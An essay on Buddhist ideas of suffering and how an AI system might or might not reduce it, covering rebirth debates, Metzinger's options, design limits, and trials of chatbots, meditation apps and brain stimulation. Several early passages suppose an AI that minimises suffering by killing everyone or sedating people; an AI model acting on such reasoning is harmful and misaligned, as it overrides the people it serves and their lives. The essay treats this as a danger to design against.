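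Early Buddhists evidently also knew the idea that killing people could liberate them. In *The Mass Suicide of Monks in Discourse and Vinaya Literature*, Anālayo translates a canonical tale in which a deity congratulates a killer for bringing monks to nirvana. The deity belongs to Māra, the tempter of Buddhist mythology, so the tale presents the idea as a temptation.

A designer could build a rule like this into a machine. The rule would forbid the machine to act on step 4 but leave the reasoning unchanged, since an empty world would still contain no suffering. The related warning that killing harms the killer through the karma it creates is less useful here, because a machine may have no next life and no mind to damage.

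The remaining reply is that Buddhists aim at nirvana, which is the end of craving rather than annihilation. Some discourses make this reply harder to defend. In Pure Dhamma's *AN 9.34 Extinguishment is Bliss*, Sāriputta calls nirvana bliss, and a monk named Udāyī asks what is blissful about it if nobody feels anything there. Sāriputta answers that the absence of feeling is what is blissful. He then describes a series of ever quieter meditations. In each one, the return of what the meditator has just left behind is an affliction, as pain would be to a happy person. Even "equanimous bliss" becomes an affliction to someone who has gone beyond it. In the last state, perception and feeling stop.

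Taken alone, this implies that feeling nothing is better than any pleasure, and an AI system acting on it might offer everyone a general anaesthetic. But Sāriputta adds that the meditator who reaches the last state has "seen with wisdom" and that their defilements end. An anaesthetic stops feeling only temporarily and leaves the patient's craving unchanged.

In another discourse, *Aṅguttara Nikāya* (AN) 10.7, Sāriputta recalls perceiving that "the cessation of existence is nibbāna". The Pali word for existence here, *bhava*, also means "becoming", the link in dependent origination that leads to a further birth, so the phrase need not mean annihilation. Sāriputta was also describing a meditation from which he had come back. He was alive during it and says he was still perceiving something.

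### When rebirth is dropped

Many modern Buddhists don't believe in rebirth. In *Clarifying Why I Am Not a Buddhist*, the philosopher Evan Thompson (2020) describes one group who see Buddhism as a path to human flourishing. They treat awakening as a psychological state of well-being instead of a release from the cycle of lives.

Jan Westerhoff, a scholar of Buddhist philosophy, argued in a 2017 chapter that dropping rebirth makes Buddhism incoherent. If the mind stops when the body does, death ends suffering completely and permanently, and nobody needs ethics, meditation or wisdom to end it. Buddhist practice would be a worse method, since it usually only reduces suffering. Westerhoff considers this conclusion absurd, and infers that Buddhists should keep rebirth and look for theories of the mind compatible with it.

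Amod Lele, a Buddhist philosopher, quotes this argument in *In defence of Buddhism without rebirth* (Indian Philosophy Blog, 2017). He finds its logic hard to dispute and extends it to Mahāyāna Buddhists, who want to end everyone's suffering. Without rebirth, their ideal would seem to be the extinction of all life. In *A Buddhist argument against rebirth* (2019), on the same blog, Lele mentions the Saṃsāramocakas, a group who supposedly killed people to free them from suffering. Only their opponents wrote about them, and they may never have existed.

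Lele nevertheless rejects rebirth. He compares Westerhoff's proposal to creation science, because it starts from a doctrine and then looks for evidence. The evidence that minds depend on brains is strong, and even the psychiatrist Ian Stevenson, who collected apparent cases of rebirth, called them only "suggestive". Lele also argues that people believe in an afterlife out of attachment to the self, which Buddhists are supposed to give up. That may well explain why the belief is popular, but it doesn't make this comforting belief false.

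Without rebirth, the strongest traditional reply to the idea that ending life would end suffering no longer works. The warning about craving for non-existence still describes people accurately, but it doesn't restrain a machine. The claim that killing harms the killer can also be made about this life alone. Love of All Wisdom's *Is the eudaimonist proposition true* (2020) cites Charles Goodman, a philosopher who writes on Buddhist ethics, as saying that a murderer comes to see the world as a hostile place where nobody can be trusted. This is plausible for human murderers, but it gives a machine no reason to stop, and someone who left no survivors would have no enemies to fear.

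The reply about nirvana is only partly convincing. In a comment on Lele's post, Thompson observes that final nirvana, after an arahant's death, is the cessation of the aggregates, and Buddhists recognise no self apart from them. Without rebirth, it is hard to say how this differs from what materialists expect to happen to everyone. But nirvana *during* life still clearly differs from death, because a living arahant has a mind without craving, whereas a dead person, on the materialist view, has no mind.

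Lele himself rejects step 2. In *Beyond the removal of suffering* (Indian Philosophy Blog, 2017), he grants that everything in life may be dukkha but says that some of it is worth it anyway. He chose marriage over a monastery because he thought a life without joy was not worth living. On this view, reducing suffering is one goal among others, so the choice between practice and death no longer depends only on which leaves less suffering.

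Westerhoff doubts that such a view would still be Buddhism. Lele replies that most Buddhists have cared about other things in practice, citing the murals of the *Rāmāyana*, a much-loved epic, in Thailand's most sacred temple. In *Naturalizing Śāntideva's eudaimonism* (Love of All Wisdom, 2017), he concedes that Śāntideva was too uncompromising to accept this answer. Yet Śāntideva's poem contains a prayer that all beings may have immeasurable life, which would be odd if the ideal were an empty world. A designer can use Lele's answer without settling whether it is Buddhist.

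### Whether flawed experience is bad experience

In *Is Buddhism without rebirth ‘nihilism with a happy face’?*, the philosopher Calvin Baker accepts that all unawakened experience is dukkha but denies that it must therefore be bad on balance, just as a literary masterpiece with one typo is still a masterpiece. He imagines someone walking by a lake as sunlight breaks through the clouds, who feels uplifted and grateful to be alive. Some part of the walker's mind may want brighter colours or sweeter birdsong. The view won't last, and everything the walker loves will eventually die. So the moment is dukkha, but it is hard to believe that it would have been better not to have it.

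Baker reads the Buddha's comparison with the leper as a criticism of craving, though it can easily be taken to mean that pleasure is really pain. In the same conversation, the Buddha calls the pleasures of the gods "more excellent and sublime" than human ones, which suggests that human ones have some excellence too. Buddhists have criticised life as a god for being so enjoyable that one forgets to practise.

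Baker then considers a weaker form of pessimism, according to which some moments are good but dukkha always outweighs the good over an unawakened lifetime. He answers that experiences depend on causes, so the right causes could make a whole life good on balance. This seems right, and it means that step 1 no longer supports the argument, since ending experience would destroy things worth having.

But Baker is willing to grant, from a Buddhist perspective, that total human welfare has been negative so far and is negative today. This is consistent with his thesis, which is only that unawakened lives *can* be good. However, a machine that added up everyone's good and bad experiences, got a negative total and expected little improvement could accept everything Baker says about the lake and still reach step 4.

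### Metzinger's six options

Thomas Metzinger's *Suffering* (2016) offers a working definition of suffering with four necessary conditions, without claiming that together they are sufficient. The first is conscious experience. The second is a conscious model of oneself, which makes a pain feel like one's own. The third is negative valence, meaning that the subject wants the state to end. The fourth, which Metzinger calls "transparency", is that the subject can't experience the state as something its mind has constructed, so the awfulness seems real and the subject can't step back from it.

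By this definition, a person in a truly neutral moment isn't suffering. Metzinger suspects that such moments are rare, and that people often say "neutral" when they mean a mild discomfort they have given up trying to change. In a pilot study at his university in Mainz, philosophy students received ten text messages a day for a week and decided each time whether they would choose to relive the moment just before. On average, they said yes about 31% of the time. Metzinger doesn't treat this as significant data. It is also weak evidence about suffering, because a person can be content while brushing their teeth and still not want to relive it.

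From the four conditions he derives six logically possible ways to minimise suffering.

| Option | What goes | What happens to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1. End existence | All sentient beings, or in a milder version all future ones | Dies, or is never born |
| 2. End consciousness | All experience | No longer experiences anything |
| 3. End self-consciousness | The sense that experiences are one's own | Lives on, without a sense of self |
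| 4. End preferences | Anything that life could frustrate | Lives on, wanting nothing |
| 5. End transparency | The impression that one's model of oneself is a real self | Lives on, with wishes that no longer seem to be "mine" |
| 6. Identify with consciousness as a whole | The division between a subject and its experiences | Lives on, without an individual point of view |

The first two options remove the sufferer, and the other four remove or alter a condition of suffering while experience continues. Nothing in Metzinger's definition makes the other four preferable. He assumes that reducing suffering matters much more than increasing happiness, but he sees a danger in giving a machine that value, which he calls the problem of the "benevolent antinatalist robot" (an antinatalist thinks it wrong to bring new beings into existence). A robot whose highest priority was to minimise involuntary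 suffering might silently prepare to exterminate every sentient creature for ethical reasons.

The last four options resemble Buddhist goals to different degrees. Metzinger associates ending self-consciousness with Buddhist philosophy and ending preferences with equanimity. But the Buddha preferred to lie down when his back hurt, so ending all preferences goes further than ending craving. Ending transparency is closer to what the texts describe, because wishes and frustrations could still arise without the person seeing them as part of a self. Channa regarded nothing as his own but still found his pain unbearable, which suggests that someone could lose this sense of ownership and still suffer. Metzinger presents all of these as logical possibilities and does not say how to bring them about.

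### What a designer would have to add

Measuring average suffering instead of total suffering would not block the inference. Total suffering is zero in an empty world, and the average falls whenever someone who suffers more than average dies. Socrethics compares Buddhism with negative preference utilitarianism, the view that one should minimise frustrated preferences and that satisfied ones have no value of their own. Buddhists avoid that theory's bleak conclusion because they believe in rebirth and regard nirvana as a perfect state, while the theory treats non-existence as neutral. A machine instructed to minimise dukkha, but with no Buddhist beliefs, would be following much the same theory.

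A designer would first have to change what counts as success. The Buddha told Koṭṭhika to give up his desire for the eye, not the eye itself. Likewise, the system should aim to weaken craving and ignorance in people who remain alive. A death would then count as a failure to help. The system would get no credit for an empty world, or for permanent sedation, which leaves a person's tendencies to crave and resent unchanged. The aim should also be limited to people who already exist, because the system might otherwise create more people in order to free them.

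The system would also need a prohibition that no calculation could outweigh. It must not kill anyone, permanently end anyone's consciousness or encourage anyone to die. To exclude Metzinger's milder version, it must also not stop people from having children. The monastic rule is a good model because it makes no exception for compassion, which is the reason this system would have for ending lives.

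A system with only these limits might still regard every life as a regrettable source of dukkha that it was not allowed to remove, and it would always have a motive to find exceptions. It would therefore also have to value Lele's joys and Baker's walk by the lake for their own sake, so that it had a reason to want people to go on living.

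## Whether one being can end another's suffering

An AI system could weaken people's craving only if an outsider can do so, and the Buddha seems to have thought that none can. Verse 165 of the Dhammapada, a popular collection of his sayings in Pali, ends "no one can purify another" in the translation on Access to Insight. In verse 276, from the same site's *Maggavagga*, he tells his followers that they must make the effort themselves, because Buddhas only point the way.

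Verse 165 is about the good and evil that people do, and "purity" there means freedom from defilements such as craving. Neither verse concerns pain relief. A monk who took both verses literally could still fetch medicine for a sick friend, but he couldn't remove the friend's craving and ignorance.

### Why nobody can hand over insight

Buddhists hold that a person's ignorance ends through insight gained in their own experience. In *Points of Controversy*, a translation of a canonical record of debates between early schools, the Theravādin speaker assumes that nobody can give such a state to someone else. His opponents hold that giving is a mental state, not the thing given. He asks whether people could then also give away feeling, mindfulness or understanding, clearly expecting them to find the idea absurd.

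*Points of Controversy* also records a debate over whether one person can give happiness to another. The Theravādin asks whose happiness it would be, since the giver can't hand over their own. His opponents quote the monk Udāyin in reply, who praised the Buddha for ridding his followers of many sufferings and giving them many kinds of happiness.

Udāyin's remark is a fair objection. A comedian makes an audience laugh without handing over any amusement, so what one person does can cause an event in another person's mind. The fact that insight happens in the sufferer's own mind therefore doesn't by itself show that an outsider can't cause it. The argument is incomplete without a more specific claim about insight.

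The best reason to think that one being cannot end another's suffering is that ending it takes insight. Insight is a kind of understanding, and understanding depends on how a person came by it. A student who writes down a proof at a friend's dictation has a correct proof but may be unable to answer questions about it. Similarly, a machine that could implant the firm belief that everything passes might not end anyone's craving, since most people already believe this if asked, and they crave things anyway. To see it in the way Buddhists mean, they have to examine their own experience, and it is hard to make sense of anyone else doing that for them.

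The argument from understanding shows only that nobody can have an insight *for* someone else, in the way a neighbour can pay someone's debt for them. A person might still *enable* another's insight by supplying what they need to reach it themselves, as a driving instructor does for a learner. Verse 276 allows for this, since pointing the way helps someone who is lost. *Causing* an insight would mean bringing it about whatever the other person contributes, as an anaesthetist brings about unconsciousness. It is a separate question whether an outsider could do this, by getting a person to look or by changing the brain so that looking comes easily.

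Outsiders can make craving worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics in Indian Buddhism* reports an argument by Bryce Goodman that companies which harvest data on people's behaviour distort those people's perception and aggravate their ignorance, craving and aversion. If he is right, verse 165 is too strong as a psychological claim, because it also says that people are defiled only by themselves. Outsiders may still have less power to end craving than to feed it, because an app can feed a craving without its user understanding anything, whereas on the Buddhist account ending the craving takes understanding. But a helper who blocked the app would be doing more than pointing the way.

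### Leather for the feet

Śāntideva's case for working on one's own mind is the best known. In the *Bodhicaryāvatāra*, his poem on the training of a bodhisattva, he asks where anyone would find enough leather to cover the whole earth. He answers, in the translation that Tsadra Foundation prints, that the leather on the soles of one's shoes does the same job. In the next verse he concludes that he can't restrain everything outside him but can restrain his own mind.

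Śāntideva compares training the mind to wearing shoes instead of covering the whole earth with leather. His argument depends on how much work each takes, which can change. Nobody can remove every external cause of suffering, but people already remove some, and a society with capable machines could remove many more. Training the mind would still be the better approach to suffering that machines can't prevent, such as that of bereavement and old age. The comparison also leaves more room for helpers than Śāntideva mentions, because few people make their own shoes. A helper could fit the training to a person and correct it when needed, as a cobbler fits and repairs shoes, but the person would still have to practise.

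A few verses earlier, Śāntideva considers people who think that perfect generosity would mean ridding the world of poverty. He asks how the Buddhas of the past could have perfected it when the world is still poor. In a commentary included in Tsadra Foundation's *Bodhicaryāvatāra · Verse 5.9*, the Tibetan scholar Gyaltsap Je (1364–1432) answers that they must have perfected it, since they became Buddhas. Śāntideva concludes in verse 5.10 that generosity is a state of mind, the willingness to give everything to everyone. According to another commentary from Tsadra Foundation, his opponents treat material things as primary and measure generosity by how many people it makes rich.

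Anyone who doubts that past Buddhas were perfectly generous can reject Śāntideva's argument at the start. Even if the argument works, its conclusion is about givers, not about whether their gifts help the people who receive them. If a devoted doctor loses most of her patients in an epidemic, her medicine may still have helped the others. A machine that distributed food could relieve hunger even if it had no generosity in Śāntideva's sense.

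### A good friend and a meal

The Buddha's attendant, Ānanda, once said that having good friends was half of the spiritual life. The Buddha corrected him, saying it was the whole of it. In *Half (of the Holy Life)*, he explains that one can expect a monk with admirable friends to develop the eightfold path. Later in the discourse, in Reading Faithfully's *Saṁyutta Nikāya 45.2 Upaḍḍhasutta*, he adds that beings escape birth, ageing, death and sorrow by relying on him as a good friend.

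Several earlier translators took the key phrase to mean a monk who is a friend *of* the good. In a note on dhamma.gift, Bhikkhu Bodhi argues that they misunderstood the grammar, and that a good friend is a spiritual friend who gives advice, guidance and encouragement. On his reading, the whole of the spiritual life depends on help from others, whereas someone could be a friend of the good alone. 84000's *The Sūtra on Reliance upon a Virtuous Spiritual Friend*, from the Tibetan canon, places the same exchange shortly before the Buddha's death, which would make it advice to people about to lose him as their own spiritual friend.

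The discourse doesn't contradict the Dhammapada, because the monk still follows the path himself, even if a friend makes it likely that he will. But it describes the friend's help much more warmly than the remark about pointing the way does, and it suggests that very few people follow the path without such help.

Sometimes a person needs food before teaching. Ancient Buddhist Texts' *The Story about a Certain Lay Disciple*, from the traditional commentary on the Dhammapada, is about a poor man in Āḷavi. The Buddha perceives that the man is ready for insight and travels thirty leagues to teach him. That morning the man's ox strays, and he decides to find it before going to listen. The townspeople serve the Buddha a meal and wait for him to speak, but he stays silent until the man arrives in the afternoon, hungry and tired. The Buddha asks whether any food is left and has someone feed the man.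 Once the man has eaten, his mind grows calm. The Buddha then teaches him the four noble truths, and he reaches stream-entry, the first of the four stages of awakening.

The monks are indignant because the Buddha has never done such a thing before. He explains that a man suffering from hunger could not have understood the teaching. Then he speaks verse 203 of the Dhammapada, in which hunger is the worst sickness and conditioned things are the worst suffering.

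The meal ended the man's painful hunger and enabled him to follow an explanation. A neighbour could also have helped him by looking for the ox, which would have saved everyone time. None of this help was sufficient for insight. The Buddha had picked this man out because he was already close to it, and the rest of the crowd, who had presumably eaten, walked a little way with the Buddha afterwards and turned back. This is also a single story from a commentary, which notes that the canon has no other case of the Buddha asking about food like this. Still, the claim that hunger makes it hard to follow a teaching is plausible by itself, and teachers see a mild version of this in classes just before lunch.

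### Merit and Amida's vow

Some Buddhist practices look like attempts to end someone else's suffering for them. Families in Sri Lanka and Thailand give food to monks and dedicate the merit, the good karma of the gift, to dead relatives. Theravāda writers commonly explain that the dead relative learns of the gift and rejoices in it, and that this rejoicing is the relative's own good mental act, which the family has prompted. If merit were instead transferred directly, the practice would be hard to reconcile with verse 165.

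Early Buddhists noticed a similar difficulty with causing another person's happiness. In *Points of Controversy*, one school denies that a worthy recipient can make a gift more fruitful for the giver, because the recipient would then be producing someone else's happiness. The Theravādin disagrees, pointing out that the Buddha called certain people supremely worthy of gifts. The Theravādins denied that anyone could bestow happiness on another, but they still accepted that one person's character affects what another gains.

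Pure Land Buddhists, who are especially numerous in Japan, go furthest in crediting another being with ending a person's suffering. They rely on Amida, a Buddha who vowed long ago that people who sincerely trusted him would be born after death in his Pure Land, where nothing obstructs awakening. Shinran (1173–1263), the founder of the largest Japanese Pure Land school, contrasted "self-power" with "other-power" and taught that a person can contribute nothing to their own liberation. He held that even the person's trust is a gift from Amida, and that their own effort mainly gets in the way.

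Shinran did not expect devotees to be free of craving in this life. In the *Tannishō*, a record of his sayings, a disciple confesses that reciting Amida's name brings him little joy and that he feels no hurry to reach the Pure Land. Shinran says he has the same trouble and attributes it to their blind passions. A devotee may still worry less about death, which would relieve some painful suffering. A machine could not take Amida's place, because the doctrine rests on a particular Buddha's vow and his immense store of merit. Still, the doctrine shows that Buddhists do not all apply the principle that "no one can purify another" in the same way.

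### Whether better conditions are a remedy

Much of what an AI system could do for people would involve changing their circumstances, which some classical authors thought nearly pointless. In *Disengaged Buddhism*, Lele (2019) collects Indian texts whose authors reject social and political action, and he finds two main reasons. They thought the important causes of suffering either lie in the sufferer's mind or are things like old age that no government can abolish. They also thought that governing harms whoever does it.

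In one early discourse, the Buddha wonders whether anyone could rule without killing or confiscating. Māra, the tempter, urges him to try and points out that he could turn the Himalayas to gold. The Buddha replies that even two mountains of gold would not be enough for one person. In another discourse, the gods gather round a dying householder named Citta and ask him to wish for rebirth as a "wheel-turning" king, the ideal ruler under whom everyone prospers. He refuses because that too is impermanent. According to the texts, every future Buddha has the option of becoming such a king and turns it down.

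Śāntideva wrote that "all fears and immeasurable sufferings arise from the mind alone". On Lele's reading, a bodhisattva gives people things mainly so that they will listen to the teaching, and the things themselves do them no real good. But in the verses that follow, Śāntideva also traces the weapons and burning iron of the hells to an evil mind, so he evidently meant that people's past deeds produce the places where they suffer. A famine victim's hunger begins in a mind only if this doctrine of karma is true. Otherwise it begins with a failed harvest, and Śāntideva's claim holds only for the suffering that craving causes.

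The argument about rulers concerns what happens to the helper. In one story of the Buddha's previous lives, a prince who sees his father punishing criminals pretends to be deaf and mute so that he will never have to be king. Candrakīrti, a seventh-century Madhyamaka philosopher, considers the objection that a king who punishes the wicked protects the good. He answers that the king believes he is only doing his job but still incurs the bad karma. An AI system that searched for benefit fraud might have no mind that the work could harden, but the officials who assigned it that work would be in much the same position as the king.

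Engaged Buddhists, whose movement is about a hundred years old, think Buddhists should act against poverty, war and injustice. Yarnall (2000), in *Engaged Buddhism*, divides scholars of the movement into "traditionists", who hold that Buddhism was socially engaged from the beginning and that Westerners misperceived it as withdrawn, and "modernists", who find social engagement only latent in the older tradition. Lele complains that both groups assume activism is good and hardly ever answer writers who argued against it, though he doesn't claim those writers were right.

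Both sides appeal to the same discourse, DN 26. A king who otherwise rules well fails to give to the needy, so poverty spreads, people start stealing and violence follows. Over many generations the human lifespan falls from 80,000 years to ten, and even family members attack one another. Then a group of survivors decides to stop killing, and lifespans slowly rise again. Stephen Jenkins, whom Lele quotes, reads the story as showing that material well-being is a prerequisite for moral development. Lele points out that the recovery begins when material conditions are near their worst. He prefers Steven Collins's view that the story is meant to loosen listeners' attachment to the rise and fall of societies. The Buddha begins and ends the discourse by telling his monks to be islands to themselves.

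Lele is right that the survivors improved without first becoming rich, so well-being can't be strictly necessary for improvement. But it can still matter a great deal, since in the story poverty made people worse, and the king could have prevented it by giving. A king who heard this story would be wise to give grain to the poor, even if a monk might just return to his meditation.

Other texts support the engaged side more plainly. In the "Discourse on Debt", which Tricycle quotes, the Buddha says that poverty, borrowing, paying interest and being hounded by creditors are all "suffering in the world" for a layperson. In a passage from Śāntideva's other main work, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, a bodhisattva commits a serious fault by neglecting, even for a moment, to work at stopping all beings' present and future pain. Lele could reply that teaching is the way to stop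 it, which is reasonable for future pain, but a starving person needs food to relieve present pain.

The philosopher Michael McGhee may give the most defensible version of the engaged Buddhist reply in Daily Philosophy's *What's So Wrong With Engaged Buddhism?* He is answering Ian Kidd, who thinks engaged Buddhists project their own politics onto the Buddha. McGhee says Buddhists have the same reasons as anyone else to oppose injustice and don't need to find them in scripture. He thinks they should look to scripture for guidance on how to be activists without hating their opponents. He also grants Kidd's point that dukkha comes from within the person and that relieving particular miseries doesn't end it.

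With that concession, the two sides are mostly talking about different forms of dukkha. Better conditions relieve a lot of painful suffering, but the disengaged writers had in mind craving and ignorance, which no amount of gold will remove. The two sides still disagree about priorities, and rebirth sharpens that disagreement, since a person rescued from poverty today will be born again, perhaps into something worse. Queen (2024) describes traditional Buddhists as regarding wealth and poverty as ultimately inconsequential for liberation. A monk has one lifetime and must choose how to divide it between these aims. A machine that could manage a food supply and answer questions about meditation at the same time would face less of a choice, though the people paying for it might still have to choose between them.

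### What each kind of help reaches

The table sorts these kinds of help by the form of suffering and by what the helper changes.

| Form | Circumstances | Body or brain | Learning and practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painful suffering | Do it for them: find the ox, pay the debt | Cause relief: a meal, an anaesthetic | Enable them to bear pain with less distress |
| Suffering of change | Do it for them: guard or replace what they could lose | Cause a particular craving to weaken, as semaglutide seems to | Enable them to enjoy things without demanding that they last |
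| Conditioned suffering | Enable practice: safety, free time, fewer provocations | Enable practice: end hunger or exhaustion | Enable insight: a good friend's advice and encouragement |

The entries for conditioned suffering are all forms of enabling. Shinran would add that Amida causes this suffering to end after death. Someone might argue that a precise enough change to the brain could cause insight in this life. The argument from understanding makes this doubtful but doesn't rule it out, because a person might do the looking themselves even if their ability to look came entirely from a machine.

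"Enable" also covers help of very different strengths. A quiet room makes practice slightly easier, whereas the man in Āḷavi would have understood nothing that day without his meal. If a helper supplied the food, the quiet and the right instruction at the right moment, and nine out of ten people then gained insight, they would still have done it themselves, but the difference between that and being cured would hardly matter to them.

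### Whether the teacher has to be human

Nobody in ancient India asked whether a machine could be a good friend, and the texts can support either answer. Bodhi's note defines a good friend by their actions, and a program can give advice, guidance and encouragement, as existing AI teachers do with varying success. In one Pure Land scripture, birds in Amida's land sing about the eightfold path. According to the scripture, Amida created them to spread the teaching, and they are not animals reborn there for past misdeeds. They come close to being artificial teachers, although a Buddha is a more qualified designer than any software company.

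People can also follow the teaching without a teacher, at least in principle. In DN 26 the Buddha tells the monks to take the Dhamma, his teaching, as their only refuge. More common formulas add the Buddha and the monastic community, and Lele suspects that they are missing here because neither may exist in the dark age predicted in the story. If so, people could still practise from whatever record of the teaching had survived, and there seems to be no reason the record would have to be a book.

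According to other passages, a good friend must do more than give correct advice. The verses in Access to Insight's *Admirable friendship* describe a friend who sympathises with a person and stands by them in happiness and sorrow. In another discourse (AN 8.54), the Buddha tells a layman to spend time with people of faith, virtue, generosity and wisdom and to imitate those qualities. A machine can describe generosity well, but whether it has any to imitate depends on what kind of mind it has, if it has one. This question would matter less to a student who already had generous people around.

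The canon contains non-human advisers, some of whom give bad advice. The gods who urged Citta to wish for a throne meant well but were wrong. A better adviser appears in SN 9.14, where a monk living in a forest wades into a pond and smells a lotus. A deity of the woods calls him a thief of scent. He protests that he hasn't picked the flower, but he comes to see that the deity is concerned for him, and he asks it to speak up whenever it sees him do this again. The deity refuses, saying that it is not his hired servant and that he ought to know the way for himself. A meditation app would keep reminding him for as long as he paid for it, and he might never learn to notice his lapses without it.

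## AI teachers, meditation programs and brain stimulation: what trials show

Engineers have built machines that answer questions about Buddhist teachings, lead meditations, show meditators their own brain activity and send sound waves into the brain. To reduce the suffering of change or conditioned suffering, these machines would have to weaken craving or ignorance. Researchers have mostly measured distress rather than craving or ignorance. A lower distress score is good evidence that painful suffering has decreased, but a person can become less distressed without craving any less.

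### Chatbots trained on Buddhist texts

The best-known Buddhist chatbot is BuddhaBot, which Seiji Kumagai's team at Kyoto University released in March 2021. In Kyoto University's *Development of Buddhist AI, AR, and VR* (2022), Kumagai writes that Buddhists have long wished they could consult the Buddha about their problems at any time, and cites a forecast that 30% of Japan's temples will close by 2040. The original BuddhaBot retrieved existing text instead of composing answers. Its successor, BuddhaBot-Plus, runs on ChatGPT. Kyoto University's *BuddhaBot, Buddhist dialogue AI, marks its first overseas release* (2025) announced an English version for monks in Bhutan.

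The Japan Times (2025) reported that 100 to 200 Bhutanese monks would try the chatbot, and that all the country's monks could have it as early as March 2027. The trial is meant to help improve the chatbot and write guidelines for using it. Nobody seems to have published a comparison between monks who use it and monks who don't, or any measure of whether users crave less.

Monks are also the people least likely to need more information about Buddhism, because they already know that everything passes and have teachers and colleagues to ask. A chatbot might make more difference to lay people who have never heard of the eightfold path, and Bhutan will consider opening it to them later. But people can learn any number of correct answers and still be ignorant in the Buddhist sense, so a useful artificial teacher would have to get them to practise.

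The Hindu monk Swami Sarvapriyananda thinks AI may help with information, training and insight but can't transmit spirituality (Anis, 2026, *They look like religious teachers. But they're AI — and millions are listening*). A Buddhist could accept that limit and still consider help with insight important, because insight is what ends craving. However, Sarvapriyananda may have meant "insight" more loosely.

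A language model could adjust each meditation session based on the meditator's account of the last one, as a good human teacher does. This is probably the most promising way for AI to help with practice, but no published trial seems to compare such guidance with a fixed recording or a human teacher on any measure of craving. The program that adjusted therapy for back pain shows that adapting help to each patient can work, although it aimed to relieve pain and disability rather than craving.

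### Meditation apps

Most of the evidence on machine-led practice comes from apps that play the same recordings to everyone. One of them, the Healthy Minds Program, combines guided meditations with short lessons. *Prevalence and Predictors of Self-Reported Adverse Experiences in Digital Meditation Training* (Beloborodova, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the program reduced psychological distress in two earlier randomised trials, with 343 and 662 participants.

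Beloborodova and colleagues analysed two newer trials of the app. In one, 351 American students with symptoms of anxiety or depression used it for two weeks. In the other, 530 adults with similar symptoms used it for four weeks. About a fifth of the adults had stopped responding by the end. Among those who answered the final questions about symptoms, 55% had a meaningful drop in depression and 61% in anxiety. But both trials compared different versions of the app, so everyone had it. People who join a study when they feel bad often feel better a month later anyway, so these percentages don't show how much the app helped.

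One of the app's four modules teaches insight into one's self-concept and mental habits, which is at least close to what Buddhists want people to examine. The student trial included a questionnaire on "experiential avoidance", the tendency to push away unwanted thoughts and feelings. This tendency resembles aversion, but the researchers used only the students' initial scores, to predict who would struggle to meditate. Comparing those scores with later ones would have been a more direct test of whether the app weakened anything like craving.

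Trials of the commercial app Headspace have a similar limitation. Zawadzki, Torok and colleagues (2025), in *App-based mindfulness meditation reduces stress in novice meditators*, measured stress in people's daily lives and found that the app reduced it. *Digital Meditation to Target Employee Stress* (2025) describes a trial in which employees either meditated with Headspace for ten minutes a day over eight weeks or went on a waiting list, and answered some of the questions again at four months. A stress score can't show whether employees feel less stressed because they are less desperate for promotion or because they now spend ten minutes a day away from work.

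Outside trials, many people may not use an app for long enough to weaken craving. Wu, De Alwis and colleagues (2026) write in *A Self-Guided Mobile Mindfulness Intervention Embedded in Daily Routines* that mindfulness programs on phones have persistent difficulty keeping users engaged. Participants in trials have more reason to continue. Students in the Healthy Minds trial, for example, earned an extra $15 if they completed 80% of the meditations.

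An older study that used no machine came closer to measuring craving. *Psychological Effects of a 1-Month Meditation Retreat on Experienced Meditators* (2016) compared 19 experienced meditators who spent a month on a silent retreat, practising eight or nine hours a day, with 19 similar people who stayed at home. The retreatants' scores rose on a scale of "non-attachment", but the researchers had not assigned people to the retreat at random. The retreatants had also just spent a month hearing that attachment causes suffering, so they knew which answers would look good. Trials of AI teachers could still use the scale, because its questions are about attachment.

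### Feedback from a brain scanner

In neurofeedback, a machine measures someone's brain activity and shows it to them while they try to change it. Researchers who combine it with meditation often target the posterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the back of the brain that is active when people think about themselves and usually less active when they concentrate on the breath. A beginner may take some time to notice that their attention has wandered to a quarrel at work, and the feedback might help them learn to notice sooner.

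*Neurofeedback Training Facilitates Awareness and Enhances Emotional Well-being* (Ganesan, Van Dam and colleagues, 2025) tested this on beginners over two days in a very powerful MRI scanner. Participants attended to their breathing for 26 seconds at a time and then saw a score on a picture of a thermometer. For 20 of them, the score showed how much activity in their own posterior cingulate had fallen. The other 20 unknowingly saw scores from someone else's brain. Everyone then did four five-minute meditations at home, and the researchers tested them again after a week. Of the 51 people who enrolled, 11 did not finish, seven because they were uncomfortable in the scanner.

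Scores for depression, anxiety and stress fell by an average of 4.8 points with real feedback and 1.6 points with false feedback. The reported effect size was 0.40, usually considered small to medium. Over the week, people who received real feedback stayed about as aware of their thoughts during meditation, while those who received false feedback became less aware.

It is less clear that the feedback worked as intended. Activity in the posterior cingulate fell about equally in both groups. The groups differed in how that activity related to activity in a region involved in deliberate control. With real feedback, the two tended to move in opposite directions, which Ganesan and colleagues interpret as more intentional control of attention. But people who had received real feedback became worse at counting their breaths, a standard test of attention. The researchers suggest that the test may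 not suit this training because counting is itself a kind of thinking. That is possible, though they had predicted an improvement. False feedback may also have taught the comparison group bad habits, which would make real feedback look better than it is.

The result is promising, but there is little good evidence for the technique so far. Treves, Greene and colleagues (2024) found nine reports that used MRI, with 177 participants in total, and nine that used electrodes on the scalp, with 242, in their review *Mindfulness-based neurofeedback*. Ganesan and colleagues note that most of the earlier MRI studies had no control group, and that one with a well-matched control group found no difference in outcomes.

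Even if feedback does teach people to stop thinking about themselves, ignorance could remain. People can think about something else for half a minute, or forget themselves while catching a ball, and still have the habit of seeing themselves as lasting. A steadier mind might make that habit easier to examine later, but this would take further practice, and the study did not test it.

### Ultrasound

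Focused ultrasound requires less of the user. A device against the head sends pulses of sound through the skull to a small target, where they temporarily alter brain activity. According to Tricycle, the neuroscientist Jay Sanguinetti and the meditation teacher Shinzen Young have been testing whether this can quiet meditators' inner chatter and increase their equanimity. Lord, Allen and colleagues define equanimity in *Enhancing Equanimity With Noninvasive Brain Stimulation* as an open and nonreactive attitude towards all sensory experiences. A person whose craving had weakened should respond to pleasant and unpleasant experiences in much this way. If ultrasound does increase equanimity, it may therefore be the closest anyone has come to weakening craving in general by acting on the brain. Young told Tricycle that participants report something like equanimity unprompted and without knowing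 that the research concerns meditation.

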